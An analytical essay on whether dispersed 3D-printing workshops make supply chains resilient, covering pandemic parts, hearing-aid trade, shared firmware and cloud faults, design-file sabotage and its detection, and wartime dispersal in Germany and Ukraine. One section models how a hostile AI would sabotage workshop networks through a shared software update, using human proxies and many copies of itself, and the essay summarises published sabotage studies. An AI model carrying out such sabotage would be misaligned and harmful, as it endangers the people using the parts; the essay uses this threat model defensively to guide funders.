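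A T-shaped connector without vents, made on the same printers, passed once it had a coating and rubber joints. So a workshop may be able to make one part but not another that looks like it. The resin-printed fittings didn't leak either, and Khonsari and colleagues rate their vents as satisfactory. But in their measurements, one of the two resin designs let out at most 15 litres a minute, below the 20 they cite as the minimum for treating patients. These were bench tests, so they don't show whether any patient came to harm.

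Makers and hospitals often skipped the usual checks to save time. The Canadian volunteers decided not to apply for a medical device licence and asked each recipient to sign a liability waiver. *COVID-19* (Parry and Banks, 2020), a review of the British response, says that some decisions bypassed device safety rules. Skipping checks may be a reasonable risk for a face shield, which a nurse can inspect before putting it on. It may be harder to justify for a vent, because a nurse can't see that it lets out too little air.

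The record gives only a rough idea of how soon factories overtook 3D printers. A Philadelphia hospital doctor asked Drexel University for face shields on 24 March 2020, and the first 90 reached hospitals on 3 April (Throckmorton, Bass and colleagues, 2021, *A Cross University-Led COVID-19 Rapid-Response Effort*). Hobbyists printed the headbands until their filament ran low, and a supplier in California had to help. Two local companies then made moulds and contributed thousands of headbands, while the hobbyists carried on. The project built about 34,000 shields in all, but Throckmorton and colleagues don't say how many had printed headbands or when the moulded ones began to arrive.

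At the end of June, Novak and colleagues expected conventional supply chains to stabilise around the middle of the year. If they were right, printers filled a gap of roughly three months. Some demand lasted longer, and Drexel was still supplying schools in October.

Only the headband of the Drexel shield was 3D-printed. The team bought or asked for the clear plastic sheet, elastic, foam and cable ties, getting some of them through a relative in the clothing trade and a Facebook friend at a plastics distributor. A planner who counted only the region's printers would have missed most of what the project needed.

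### Why printed hearing aids still cross borders

Many people expected 3D printing to bring production closer to users. Freund and colleagues cite one forecast that it would eliminate as much as 40% of world trade by 2040. They tested the idea on hearing aids because almost the whole industry switched to printing in less than 500 days in the mid-2000s.

Freund and colleagues compared exports of hearing aids before and after 2007 with exports of similar high-tech instruments. After the switch to 3D printing, hearing-aid exports were 58% higher than the comparison predicted. A second method built a separate benchmark for each of 33 exporting countries from other instruments whose exports had followed the same path before the switch. It gave an increase of 56% by 2016. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because effects at least as large appeared about 12% of the time when they repeated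 the analysis as if other, randomly chosen products had switched.

In the journal version of the paper, Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2022) used differences in when producers adopted printing to estimate that exports rose by roughly 80%. They again found no sign that production had moved closer to users.

Printing made hearing aids better and cheaper, so people bought more of them. Hearing aids are also light, so they cost little to ship. To make them, a manufacturer needed a printer, which cost about $150,000, as well as scanners, modelling software and technicians who could fit the electronics into a shell shaped to one person's ear. By 2019 one Danish company, 3Shape, controlled 90% of the market for the scanners and software. The three largest exporting countries' share of exports fell from 65% in the early 2000s to 52%, but six companies still controlled about 99% of the world market.

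Printing may reduce trade in heavy goods. Among 35 other products that manufacturers had begun to print, exports of light ones such as spectacles grew most, while imports of heavy ones, mainly machinery, fell. Freund and colleagues treat this finding as tentative because they had to assume that printing reached all 35 products in 2007. UC San Diego's *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on Global Trade* adds that the growth in trade might not last if local producers can get printers more easily.

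Workshops in many towns may still be able to make hearing-aid shells. The companies were trying to sell more hearing aids at lower cost, and nobody was paying them to prepare for an embargo. A government that wants more production sites has to pay for them. If it subsidises printers but lets companies decide where to put them, it may well end up with a more efficient export industry and no extra protection.

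### Spare parts for machines already in use

Mass production is the hardest task for a local workshop, and repairs are much easier. The US destroyer needed only one pump rotor, and no manufacturer would make a $20,000 mould for a single part. A printed rotor can cost many times as much as a mass-produced one and still save money if the alternative is buying a whole pump.

Armed forces also have more reason than most users to make parts where they need them, because an enemy may be attacking their supply lines. In an April 2025 memorandum, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to extend 3D printing to operational units by 2026. The order shows how much the Pentagon expects from field workshops, but not how many parts they have made. Individual parts, such as the rotor in 2025 and the corroding seal housing in 2026, are still better evidence of what these workshops can make.

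The Navy can approve its two parts itself because it owns the ship, but a town's waterworks would have to satisfy a regulator, and perhaps an insurer, that a printed rotor won't break up inside the pump or contaminate the water. A government could make approval easier by paying a laboratory, before an emergency, to test the most useful parts and publish approved files and settings for them. Each workshop would then only have to prove that it could follow the instructions.

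Local workshops can also make many replacement parts for civilian equipment. A broken cover, lever or impeller can stop a pump whose motor and electronics still work. According to Arbabian, BMW prints parts for older models to avoid keeping old production lines open. The workshop has to get to the part in time, however, and it helps if someone has measured the part before it breaks.

### Sorting the goods

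| Good | What a local workshop can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Face-shield frames, brackets, clamps, simple tools | Make them now | They need one common material, and a user can see or feel most defects |
| Test swabs, valve bodies, pump rotors | Make them once a laboratory has approved the design, material and workshop | The shapes are manageable, but a hidden fault can hurt someone |
| Pumps, ventilators, generators, lorries | Keep them running by making some of their spare parts | The whole machine also contains motors, bearings and electronics |
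| Advanced chips | Nothing useful | Features measured in billionths of a metre need cleanrooms and highly specialised machines |
| Large power transformers | Make a few outer fittings | The core and windings need special steel, heavy cranes and high-voltage testing |
| Most drug ingredients | Little beyond repairing the equipment that makes them | They need controlled chemical reactions and purification |

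A single product can fall into more than one row. Many pump seals, for instance, use a spring to press together two extremely flat rings of carbon or ceramic, with rubber around them. A machinist could make the metal housing but would usually have to buy the rings. Waterworks could store the rings, which take up little room, and have the bulkier housings made when needed. Some older pumps instead use a rope-like packing that a mechanic can cut to length.

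Chips are the clearest example of a good best made in large plants. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on leading chips, and a new factory can cost more than $20 billion. A town that wants protection against a chip shortage can keep spare control boards or choose equipment that accepts several types of chip.

Local workshops can't make large power transformers, which change the voltage on the transmission grid and can weigh hundreds of tonnes. The core consists of thin sheets of a special magnetic steel that few mills produce. Workers wrap the copper windings in insulation, dry them under vacuum because a little moisture can cause a failure at high voltage, and immerse them in oil. Buyers commonly wait two years or more for a new transformer. A local workshop may be able to make a replacement valve or cooling-fan bracket to keep a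 transformer running, but it can't rewind one that has burned out. Spare transformers, and designs that fit more than one substation, would protect the grid better than local printers would.

Printers and cutting machines can't make drug ingredients because they shape a material without changing its molecules. Making a drug ingredient usually takes a series of chemical reactions, each with its own reagents and waste, and an invisible trace of the wrong by-product can be poisonous. Pharmacists can mix some medicines from ingredients in stock, and companies have printed tablets, but both methods still require a supply of the drug ingredient.

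### The dependence on large plants

A serious objection is that much of what looks like local production is only the last step of a long chain. A household can generate electricity with solar panels, but it can't make the panels. Similarly, a workshop can print a valve body, but theaser, motors and chips in its machine came from distant factories. Vernon points out that raw materials such as steel and plastic come from enormous plants, because many markets use them and large scale makes them cheap. If the workshops all rely on those plants, an attacker could hit the plants instead of the workshops.

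No town could rebuild its own workshop from local materials, and a network of printers would gradually stop working over the years if the world stopped making electronics. This dependence matters much less in a disruption of a few months, because a printer keeps working after its manufacturer closes and filament takes up little space in storage. Novak and colleagues found a median of 31 g for a face shield, so one tonne of filament is enough for about 32,000.

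Storing feedstock instead of parts also means that nobody has to predict which parts will run short. Suppose a group of hospitals uses 200 kinds of small plastic part. Keeping 500 of each would mean storing 100,000 parts. If only four kinds run short, the hospitals need 2,000 parts, and at 30 g each a workshop could print them from 60 kg of filament. This works only for parts that can all use the same plastic and that someone has already tested.

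A workshop's own time to survive depends on whichever input runs out first. A metal-printing shop with a year's supply of powder and two months of argon will stop after two months, or sooner if its only laser fails. Before paying for a site, a funder should ask for a full list of what the site consumes and how long each item would last. Filament printers and ordinary cutting machines can usually run longer without resupply than metal printers, though they can make fewer of the parts that engineers most want.

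The objection to small plants holds almost completely for chips, transformers and drug ingredients, but it does not apply to having several large ones. Vernon argues that in most industries, unit costs stop falling with plant size before one plant could supply the whole world, which is why companies make cars and cement in many regions. He counts chips among the exceptions, since their costs keep falling with scale and they are cheap to ship. A second large chip plant would therefore be expensive, and a government would probably have to cover the extra cost for as long as it wanted the plant to stay open.

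## Testing whether many sites would fail together

Extra sites protect users only if whatever stops one of them leaves the others running. Suppose a government pays for *n* workshops, any one of which could make all the chlorine dosing valves the country needs. In a given year, each workshop has a probability *p* of a long stoppage for reasons of its own, such as a fire or a bankruptcy. A fault in something they share, such as a software update, stops all of them with probability *c*. The chance of losing every workshop in the same year is then

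*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

The first term is the chance of the shared fault. The second is the chance that the shared fault doesn't occur but every workshop fails separately. The figures in this table are illustrative and use *p* = 0.1.

| Workshops | Chance of losing all, no shared fault | With *c* = 0.02 | With *c* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% | 1.50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.10% | 0.60% |
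| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% | 0.51% |
| 10 | almost zero | 2.00% | 0.50% |

With a 2% chance of a shared fault, a second workshop greatly reduces the risk that all of them fail at once, a third reduces it a little and a fourth hardly at all. Adding more workshops cannot bring that risk below 2%. A government that already has three would gain far more by cutting the chance of a shared fault to 0.5% than by building seven more.

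It may even be worth accepting less reliable workshops in return for a lower *c*. If a mix of unfamiliar machines tripled *p* to 30% but cut *c* to 0.5%, the chance of losing all ten workshops would still be about 0.5%. The drawback is that in an ordinary year, about three of the ten would have a long stoppage instead of one.

Nobody has measured *c* for a real network of workshops, so a funder can't use the formula to make predictions. The funder can still find out what the workshops share.

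### What workshops have in common

Every printer runs firmware, the built-in software that controls its motors and heaters. *FLAW3D* (Pearce, Yanamandra and colleagues, 2021) examines the bootloader, the program that starts the machine and installs the firmware. Manufacturers use the same generic bootloaders in many products and seldom replace them after a sale. The researchers built a malicious bootloader for printers compatible with Marlin, open-source firmware that supports more than 100 models, and it reduced the strength of printed parts by up to 50%. An attacker would still have to get it onto the machines. But a funder who buys ten brands of printer may find that they all have the same weakness, and a law requiring every printer to run the same blocking software would add another shared weakness.

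Many printers also receive commands through their maker's cloud service. On 15 August 2023, a connection fault at Bambu Lab, the largest maker of cheap printers, caused print commands to build up on its servers. When the connection returned, the servers sent them all out, and idle printers started work with nobody present, according to Bambu Lab's *Update for Cloud Downtime*. TechRadar's *Did your 3D printer start printing all on its own?* reports that some printers were damaged when they started printing a second object on top of a finished one. The company offered spare parts and filament, and promised that its printers would discard out-of-date commands. An intruder in the same servers might have been able to start the same printers on purpose.

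Cloud services also depend on companies that a workshop has never dealt with. Bambu Lab's *Cloud Print Service Outage* (2025) traces a September 2025 disruption to Cogent, a network carrier. Another carrier problem interrupted cloud printing in parts of Europe in May 2026, though Bambu Lab (2026) reported that access was back to normal the same day.

The University of Texas at Austin found a more lasting dependency. Its campus network blocks certain Chinese technology under state security rules, which stopped Bambu Lab's software from working there. UT Austin's *Bambu 3D Printers*, a help page, explains that the printers' control service relied on another cloud company, which used the Chinese firm Alibaba's servers to look up its internet addresses. The rules had disabled printers that otherwise worked, because of a dependency that few buyers would have thought to check for.

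Design files can be another shared weakness. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Additive Manufacturing as a Service* (Ivkić, Buhmann and List, 2025) describes a platform that stores designs in one place and sends each customer's order to the nearest suitable print shop. Products are made locally, but every shop depends on the same platform, the same designs and Microsoft's cloud, which hosts the prototype. Computer-controlled lathes and mills also follow instruction files, so replacing printers with them would not remove the problem. Many of these machines also use electronic controllers from a few large firms, such as Fanuc and Siemens.

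Neighbouring workshops also share the electricity grid, and a power cut may stop the waterworks that need their parts as well.

### Few printer makers, and a narrow supply of titanium

The market for cheap 3D printers is highly concentrated. Four Chinese companies, Bambu Lab, Creality, Elegoo and Anycubic, shipped 88% of the world's printers priced below $2,500 in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) by the market-research firm CONTEXT. CONTEXT notes that "print farms" from China to the US sell "local production" made on these machines. Chinese makers accounted for more than 90% of shipments in this class in 2025, and Bambu Lab alone for 37%, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth*. If a planner applies the OECD's concentration index to countries,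 China's share contributes at least 0.9² = 0.81, against a threshold of 0.2.

An export ban would at first have little effect on printers already in use, but it would keep a country from adding more in an emergency, when it would want hundreds.

Metal printers come from a wider range of companies. The ten largest makers of laser powder bed fusion machines hold about 78.3% of the market, according to Manufactur3D's *AMPOWER Report 2026 Reveals AM Market Recovery*. All3DP's *Beyond Bambu Lab and Creality* lists four Chinese firms as leaders by number of machines, while EOS and Nikon SLM Solutions earn the most revenue. A buyer can therefore get machines from two countries, though perhaps not quickly. CONTEXT cites reports that demand for these machines is outstripping supply in the West.

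The supply of metal powder looks even less concentrated. Global Market Insights, a commercial research firm, estimates that the five largest suppliers had about 38% of the market in 2025, with the Swedish company Höganäs at about 12%. The estimate is rough, and there may still be chokepoints for particular metals. If titanium powder runs short, a workshop approved to print a part in titanium can't switch to steel.

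Titanium supply is more concentrated earlier in the chain, so two powder mills in different countries might depend on the same source of sponge, the porous raw metal from which titanium products are made. China's share of world sponge production rose from 40% in 2014 to 63% in 2023, according to Argus Media (2025). Aircraft makers can't buy from just any sponge supplier because they need approved grades, which were in short supply even while China had a surplus.

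### The propeller that failed in flight

Sabotage of a design file may be harder to notice than a shared fault that stops every printer, because the printers keep working and produce parts that look normal.

In *dr0wned* (2017), Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues demonstrated this on a small drone. They broke into a computer that controlled a desktop printer and replaced a propeller design with one containing a hidden weakness. The printed propeller looked sound and fitted the drone. According to the 2016 preprint, the propeller broke after 1 minute 43 seconds of flight, during a rapid climb, and the drone fell and shattered. Propellers from the original file had flown normally for more than five minutes.

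The researchers chose the target and played both attacker and victim, so the experiment shows that such sabotage is possible but not how often it would succeed. They had to print and break several propellers to find a defect that would pass a first inspection but make the propeller fail later. A hostile AI without a printer would need a human proxy, or a very good simulation, to do the same. It could cause cruder damage without testing, but workshops would probably notice.

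In the published version, Belikovetsky and colleagues add that an attacker could build the sabotage into a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The worm could search many sites for the same design or one that is similar enough. Workshops that all print from one approved file would be especially exposed.

### Detecting sabotage

Beckwith, Naicker and colleagues (2021), in *Needle in a Haystack*, tested whether people could find altered files before printing, without the original design for comparison. One team secretly altered a few files to weaken the printed parts, and a separate team searched for them using statistics and machine learning. The searchers found both altered files in a set of 180. In a set of 4,320 they found 50 of 60, and their best method raised no false alarms. All ten they missed had the same kind of alteration, a uniform change throughout the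 part, which none of their methods detected.

The searchers looked for files that differed from the rest, and Beckwith and colleagues point out that their exercise assumed the attacker had altered only a few. This is a serious limitation for a network of workshops. If an attacker changes the master copy and every site downloads it, all the files match and none stands out, so the method is weakest against faults that would affect every site.

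Another approach is to monitor the printer while it runs. In *See No Evil, Hear No Evil, Feel No Evil, Print No Evil?*, Bayens, Le and colleagues (2017) looked for malicious changes to a part's internal fill pattern and identified a faulty print of a knee implant. In *Multi-Modal Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Additive Manufacturing*, Yu, Malawade and Al Faruque (2021) describe a system that checks a printer's sound, vibration, power use and electromagnetic emissions for anything unusual.

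In *Engineering Attack Vectors and Detecting Anomalies in Additive Manufacturing*, Hasan, Sternhagen and Roy (2026) trained a model to detect sabotaged prints from printer logs. The training logs came only from normal printing. The model classified 95.4% of the test samples correctly. It missed 3.9% of the samples from sabotaged prints and raised false alarms on 5.0% of the normal ones.

In everyday use, these false alarms could far outnumber real ones. Suppose that 1 log sample in 1,000 comes from a sabotaged print. Out of 100,000 samples, the model would correctly flag about 96 of the 100 from sabotaged prints and wrongly flag about 5,000 others, so only about 1 alarm in 53 would be real. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A workshop could raise the alarm threshold, but the model would then miss more sabotage.

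Hasan and colleagues tested two printers, both made by Creality, and acknowledge that printers with closed firmware may not provide the logs. An attacker who controls the printer's computer might also be able to falsify the logs. Separate microphones and power meters, like those Yu and colleagues describe, avoid that problem as long as nobody connects them to that computer.

### Why a hostile AI would attack what the sites share

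An attacker who targets twenty workshops one at a time has to find twenty ways in, or twenty people willing to do physical damage. If each attempt has a 10% chance that somebody notices and warns the others (an invented figure), the chance of at least one warning is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An attack through one shared update might run that 10% risk only once. While bombing scattered factories takes a separate raid on each, one update can reach every printer on the same night. All the workshops would then need the same spare parts and technicians at once.

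Software also suits the abilities AI systems already have, as the incidents of July 2026 showed. An AI that relies on people to do physical work for it would have good reason to prefer the software route.

There is still a reasonable case for standard software, because twenty different systems with poor security could be worse than one with good security. A large maker can employ security staff and send every customer a fix in a day, while a small workshop with an unusual system may never update it. Hasan and colleagues cite surveys that found many printers still using factory passwords. In 2021 Pearce and colleagues reported an estimate that more than 2,500 servers running OctoPrint, a popular program for controlling printers remotely, were exposed to the internet.

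Variety may also protect less against an AI than against human hackers. A human team has limited time and will often concentrate on the most common system, whereas an AI could run many copies of itself and attack several systems at once. A funder should therefore put less weight on variety than on measures that work however clever the intruder is, such as disconnecting machines and breaking sample parts to test them.

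### Remedies and their costs

**Machines from several makers.** Suppose six workshops all use one make of printer, with a 2% chance of a fault that stops every printer of that make. The chance of losing all six workshops is about 2%. If three workshops use one make and three use another, each with its own independent 2% chance of such a fault, the chance of losing all six falls to about 0.04%. But the chance of losing at least three rises from 2% to nearly 4%, because either fault would stop three workshops. Each group of three therefore has to be able to meet essential demand on its own.

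The two makes must also be independent. If they share a cloud service with a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of losing all six rises back to 0.54%. Two makers in the same country might be subject to the same export ban. The extra cost is mostly in approval and training, since somebody has to test every part on both makes. Each make also needs its own spares.

**Operation without a network.** Most of the equipment needed to print without a network already exists. Bambu Lab's *Initial Investigation in the Bambu Cloud Temporary Outage* points customers to printing over a local network or from a memory card, and UT Austin recommends a USB stick or memory card where the printer accepts one. Staff then have to carry files to each machine and can't watch it from elsewhere. A memory card can also carry an altered file, so this remedy works best with signed files.

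Disconnecting a machine can also mean giving up software fixes. In *Bambu Lab is abusing the open source social contract*, Geerling (2026) describes blocking his printer from the internet, replacing the maker's software and no longer updating the firmware. He did this to keep control of his machine, and admits that most owners wouldn't bother. A network of workshops could instead install each update at one or two sites, test the parts made there, and wait a few weeks before updating the others. During those weeks, the other sites would still have any security flaws that the update fixes, but this matters less if they are offline.

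**Signed design files kept offline.** A digital signature is a code that a testing laboratory calculates from a file with a secret key. A workshop can check the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. Beckwith and colleagues warn that a signature doesn't protect against tampering before the signing or after the check. The laboratory should therefore print and test a part from the exact file before signing it.

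The signature has to cover the machine's instructions and settings as well as the shape of the part, so the laboratory needs a separate signed file for each printer model. The laboratory also has to protect the signing key, because anyone who steals it can approve bad files for every workshop at once. It can keep the key on a computer with no network connection and require two people to use it, which takes time but little money.

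**Testing parts on site.** Testing the finished part can catch sabotage whether it happened in the file, the firmware or the powder. In the experiments by Hasan and colleagues, parts printed with too little plastic weighed 21% to 28% less than good ones, so an ordinary scale would have found them. A scale should also catch the uniform change that no method detected in the file-searching exercise, because that change left out half the plastic. A small hidden cavity might change the weight too little to notice, and then somebody has to load a sample part until it breaks.

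If an altered file weakens every part, testing a single part can reveal the flaw, provided the test resembles real use. The drone propeller survived several climbs before it failed, so a quick spin would have revealed little, but five minutes at full speed would very probably have exposed the flaw. Breaking one part in every batch of twenty adds about 5% to the cost of the parts, plus the cost of a test rig and the operator's time. Workshops should also use test equipment that doesn't run the same software as the printers.

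The cost of keeping a local stock of feedstock depends on the material. Argus Media reported a pre-2026 market price of around $200 a kilogram for the spherical titanium powder that powder-bed printers need. At that price, a six-month stock for a workshop that uses 50 kg a month would cost $60,000. The same weight of ordinary plastic filament, at roughly $20 a kilogram, would cost $6,000. The stock should include batches from more than one supplier, since a bad batch could ruin parts at every site that bought it.

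A small backup generator can run a room of desktop 3D printers, but metal printers and cutting machines need much more power. Fuel may also be hard to get if hospitals and waterworks are running their own generators.

A funder can find some of the remaining shared faults with a drill. On an agreed day, every workshop disconnects from the internet and the grid, accepts no deliveries, and tries to make a set number of approved valves using only what it has on site. The workshops lose a day's output. UT Austin learned that its printers depended on Alibaba only because of a block on its network. A drill could have revealed, before anyone relied on the printers, that they needed the cloud. It would not reveal a hidden flaw in a design file unless the workshops also tested the valves they made.

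## What dispersal achieved when factories were under attack

Two wars show how well production spread across many sites withstands repeated attack. From 1943 to 1945, British and American bombers tried to stop Germany from making aircraft. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's arms production.

### How Germany split up its aircraft plants

The fullest account of the German case is the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). American investigators visited bombed plants, questioned the people who had run them and examined captured records. They found that the aircraft industry had prepared for air attack before the war. Companies built their new plants in open country, and the Air Ministry seldom let one building cover more than about 75,000 square feet, so a typical plant had several buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres. Most plants worked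 a single shift, which left at least half their capacity unused.

Dispersal to other towns came late. The German Air Ministry finished a plan for it in 1942, but the High Command disliked such a defensive measure and industrialists thought it inefficient. The general order came in February 1944, the month American bombers hit 23 airframe plants and three engine plants within six days. The new plan was to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and companies had moved into about 300 of these by the end of the war. Engine makers moved the work of about 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August 1944.

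The plan called for several sources of each part and even several places for final assembly. A bombing raid in May 1944 destroyed the plant at Posen that made all the tail assemblies for the fighter maker Focke-Wulf. But two other companies built the same fighter under licence, so Focke-Wulf used tails from their reserves while it set up production elsewhere. The tails fitted because the companies made their assembly jigs, the frames that hold parts in position, from common master jigs.

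German industry delivered 15,556 aircraft in 1942, 25,527 in 1943 and 39,807 in 1944. The raids of late 1943 hurt production. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), the air force accepted 725 Me 109s, its standard fighter, in July 1943 but only 357 in December. Then, between February and July 1944, monthly output of all aircraft more than doubled under the industry's heaviest bombing yet. A switch from bombers to smaller fighters explains only a little of this, because total airframe weight nearly doubled too.

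### What the move cost

The head of the industry's coordinating committee, Dr Frydag, estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers, including people to move materials, inspect parts and chase late deliveries. Junkers, one of the largest firms, spent about 50 million Reichsmarks on its moves, and moving engine production into tunnels set it back three months. During the summer of 1944, BMW moved engine production into a railway tunnel in Alsace, then had to move it back as the Allied armies approached. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the company lost more engines through these moves than through earlier bombing.

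There were too few toolmakers to build the jigs that each new site needed, and too few inspectors. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, complained that landing-gear wheels from different sources did not always match. The investigators found no conclusive evidence that production faults had reduced the aircraft's performance by more than 5 to 10%. An air force desperate for fighters may accept a loss of that size, but a waterworks needs valves that fit.

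The type of site made a large difference to the cost. Messerschmitt compared a factory hidden in a forest with one underground:

| | Forest factory at Gauting | Underground plant at Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Production space | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 sq ft |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, and still unfinished |
| Cost | 700,000 Reichsmarks | 4,076,000 Reichsmarks |
| Working time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

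Production space cost about 13 times as much per square foot underground. The forest factories were mostly wooden sheds under trees, and Allied intelligence never pinpointed any of them. But companies built only a few and used them only in the last months of the war, so the Allies had little time to find them.

German officials could also order a plant's whole workforce to its new location, a power that no peacetime funder would have or should want. In October 1944, 36% of airframe workers were foreigners, many of them forced labourers, and another 12% were prisoners of war and Jews. A company that had to recruit willing workers in each town would have taken longer to restart.

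### Fuel plants and railways

Nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel came from 13 synthetic fuel plants, which were hard to break up because each was a vast, connected chemical works. When sustained attacks began in May 1944, the plants were producing 310,000 tons of fuel a month. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. The government put as many as 350,000 men to work on repairs, dispersal and underground construction.

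The largest plant, Leuna, was running again about ten days after the first raid, but the bombers kept returning. The US Strategic Bombing Survey counted 22 attacks and found that the plant ran at an average of 9% of its capacity from the first raid to the end of the war.

German ball bearing production was also concentrated, with about half of it around the town of Schweinfurt. A raid in August 1943 cut output there to 35% of its earlier level by September. After a second raid in October, in which the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers, they did not attack the town again for four months. Meanwhile, the Germans drew on stocks, redesigned equipment to need fewer bearings and scattered the industry. The investigators found no measurable effect on essential war production. Concentration was therefore most dangerous where the attacker could attack repeatedly and users had no substitute.

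The fuel plants also supplied other industries. Two of them made 60% of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, which went into explosives and fertiliser, and the largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because it relied on hydrogen from Leuna. The fuel shortage also made the aircraft that dispersal had saved less useful. Engine makers cut the final test run from two hours to half an hour, and the air force cut pilot training. Only a minority of the new fighters appeared in combat, although the investigators could not establish how much of this was due to the shortage.

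Transport failed last, with German railways' weekly freight car loadings falling from about 900,000 in mid-August 1944 to 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Manufactured components suffered early because they travelled in small lots, which railway workers had to sort in the yards that the Allies were bombing. Dispersal had made the aircraft industry more dependent on this kind of traffic.

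Small drops in delivery reliability can severely disrupt dispersed production. Suppose an assembly site has no stocks and needs 20 deliveries to finish a batch. If each delivery has a 99% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, all 20 arrive on time in 82% of cases. If the chance falls to 95%, they do so in only 36%. By the end of the war, German companies were trying to bring their scattered work back together underground or inside huge concrete bunkers.

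### How much of the rise dispersal explains

The US Strategic Bombing Survey treats dispersal mainly as a form of damage caused by the bombing. It estimates that Germany lost production of about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when it built 53,000, and attributes roughly half the loss to dispersal and the resulting inefficiency. It also says that the loss would probably have been as large or larger if the industry had not dispersed. The investigators calculated the loss by comparing output with official plans. Frydag told them that the industry could have met those plans without the bombing, but he was not a neutral witness, because his committee had helped to draw them up.

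In this account, the 1944 rise in output came mostly from programmes approved in August and October 1943, for which companies had already ordered the materials. An emergency body called the Fighter Staff then introduced a 72-hour week and second shifts, and threatened managers with the Dachau concentration camp. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's summary gives dispersal more credit, ranking the splitting of production into small, hard-to-bomb units as the Fighter Staff's most important achievement.

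In *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) used annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the industry. They found that labour productivity rose mostly before 1942, as workers gained experience, and that later growth came from additional machines and workers. They also argue (2009) that output grew more continuously than a sudden wartime miracle would imply, helped by investment that began before the war. If they are right, the general dispersal of 1944 can't have caused much of the increase, though it may have kept the new machines in use.

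*Supplier networks in the German aircraft industry during World War II* (Scherner, Streb and Tilly, 2014) gives the most favourable view. It reconstructs the network of suppliers behind the Ju 88 bomber and concludes that outsourcing protected production quite effectively and greatly raised labour productivity at most stages. This may contradict the American investigators less than it seems to. The scattered sites of 1944 were usually branches of the same company, set up hurriedly in places such as old textile mills. An outside supplier that has made one component for years is likely to be much more efficient.

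Dispersal probably kept German output from collapsing in 1944, while earlier investment and longer hours made it rise. Nobody has a reliable figure for either effect. For a funder, the German case supports building up several established suppliers in advance more than planning to scatter one plant in an emergency.

### Ukraine's drone workshops

A small drone is far easier to assemble than a fighter aircraft. *Game of drones*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes how Ukrainian drone units ran short of money early in the full-scale invasion. Volunteers raised funds, and many people began assembling drones in home workshops. This production was harder for Russia to destroy, and makers could adapt drones to a particular unit's needs. New company registrations in aircraft manufacturing rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024.

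Sales of Ukrainian-made drones tripled from 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022 to 42.9 billion in 2024, when the country made about 2.2 million drones. OSW expected it to make more than 4.5 million in 2025, but Fox News reports that it made roughly four million. Fox News also reports that the government aims to make more than seven million in 2026, though this target isn't yet evidence of what the workshops can do.

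Reporters from Fox News visited a hidden workshop in western Ukraine where workers assembled drones at tables. One manufacturer told them that his company made about 1,000 a week. At that rate, it would make about 52,000 a year, or 1.3% of Ukraine's drone output in 2025. Russia could destroy the whole company without reducing the total much.

Some larger companies have since duplicated their production at several sites. Online.UA's *Ukraine's military-industrial complex uses "distributed production" model to counter Russian strikes* describes firms that work underground, in small hidden workshops or across several European countries. One of them, Frontline Robotics, says it could lose any single site and keep operating. It also says that constantly moving production between locations makes the company harder to run.

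The companies report higher costs and more complicated logistics, but Online.UA gives no figures for either. Neither OSW nor Online.UA counts the workshops or drones lost to strikes, so the best evidence that dispersal works is the growth in output. Funding also explains much of that growth. Ukraine's 2025 budget set aside 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, to buy domestically made drones.

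Quality has been uneven. Ukraine's drone forces use more than 250 models, built in different ways and to different standards. In December 2024 the government began requiring certificates and expert assessments for each model. This slowed deliveries to the front and, according to OSW, made corruption easier. In June 2025 the Defence Ministry opened an online platform where brigades can order directly from about a dozen approved manufacturers.

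The workshops also rely heavily on China for electric motors, lithium-ion batteries, electronics and cameras. Spreading assembly across thousands of tables does not protect production against a shortage of motors. Some drones trail optical fibre as a control cable, and about 90% of the fibre on the market is Chinese. Ukraine imports finished drones as well, and in 2024 China made 98% of those weighing up to 7 kg.

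OSW considers a crippling Chinese embargo unlikely because many goods reach Ukraine through other countries, particularly Poland, and China would have to restrict exports to everyone to stop them. OSW may be underestimating the risk, since China's 2025 licensing requirements for rare-earth exports applied to every country.

### Russian plants under Ukrainian attack

Ukraine has stopped refineries more successfully than arms factories. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian drones vs Russian defence industrial base* counts 32 long-range drone strikes between 1 January and 19 March 2025 that analysts confirmed from videos and satellite images, 24 of them on energy facilities. After the two sides agreed to stop attacking energy sites, there were another 24 confirmed strikes by the end of June, 19 of them on the arms industry.

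In a refinery, connected equipment works at high pressure and temperature, so damage to one unit can shut down the whole site, but arms factories have separate workshops. The tank factory Uralvagonzavod, about 1,700 km from the border, has at least two boiler houses, three parallel pipelines and three internal transport routes, with firewalls between buildings. This layout gives one large plant some of the protection of dispersal without long journeys between towns. Ukrainska Pravda bases its assessment on the factory's layout and does not describe any strike that has tested it.

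Russia also protects production with distance and air defences. It makes large numbers of long-range attack drones at Alabuga, an industrial zone about 1,200 km from the front. Aris (2026), in *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory*, reports that production there was still expanding in January 2026 and cites an estimate that Russia made two million drones in 2025. That month Ukraine struck a smaller drone plant in Taganrog, much closer to the front, which it had also attacked in June 2025. Ukraine's security service says the strike will reduce drone production but gives no measured loss.

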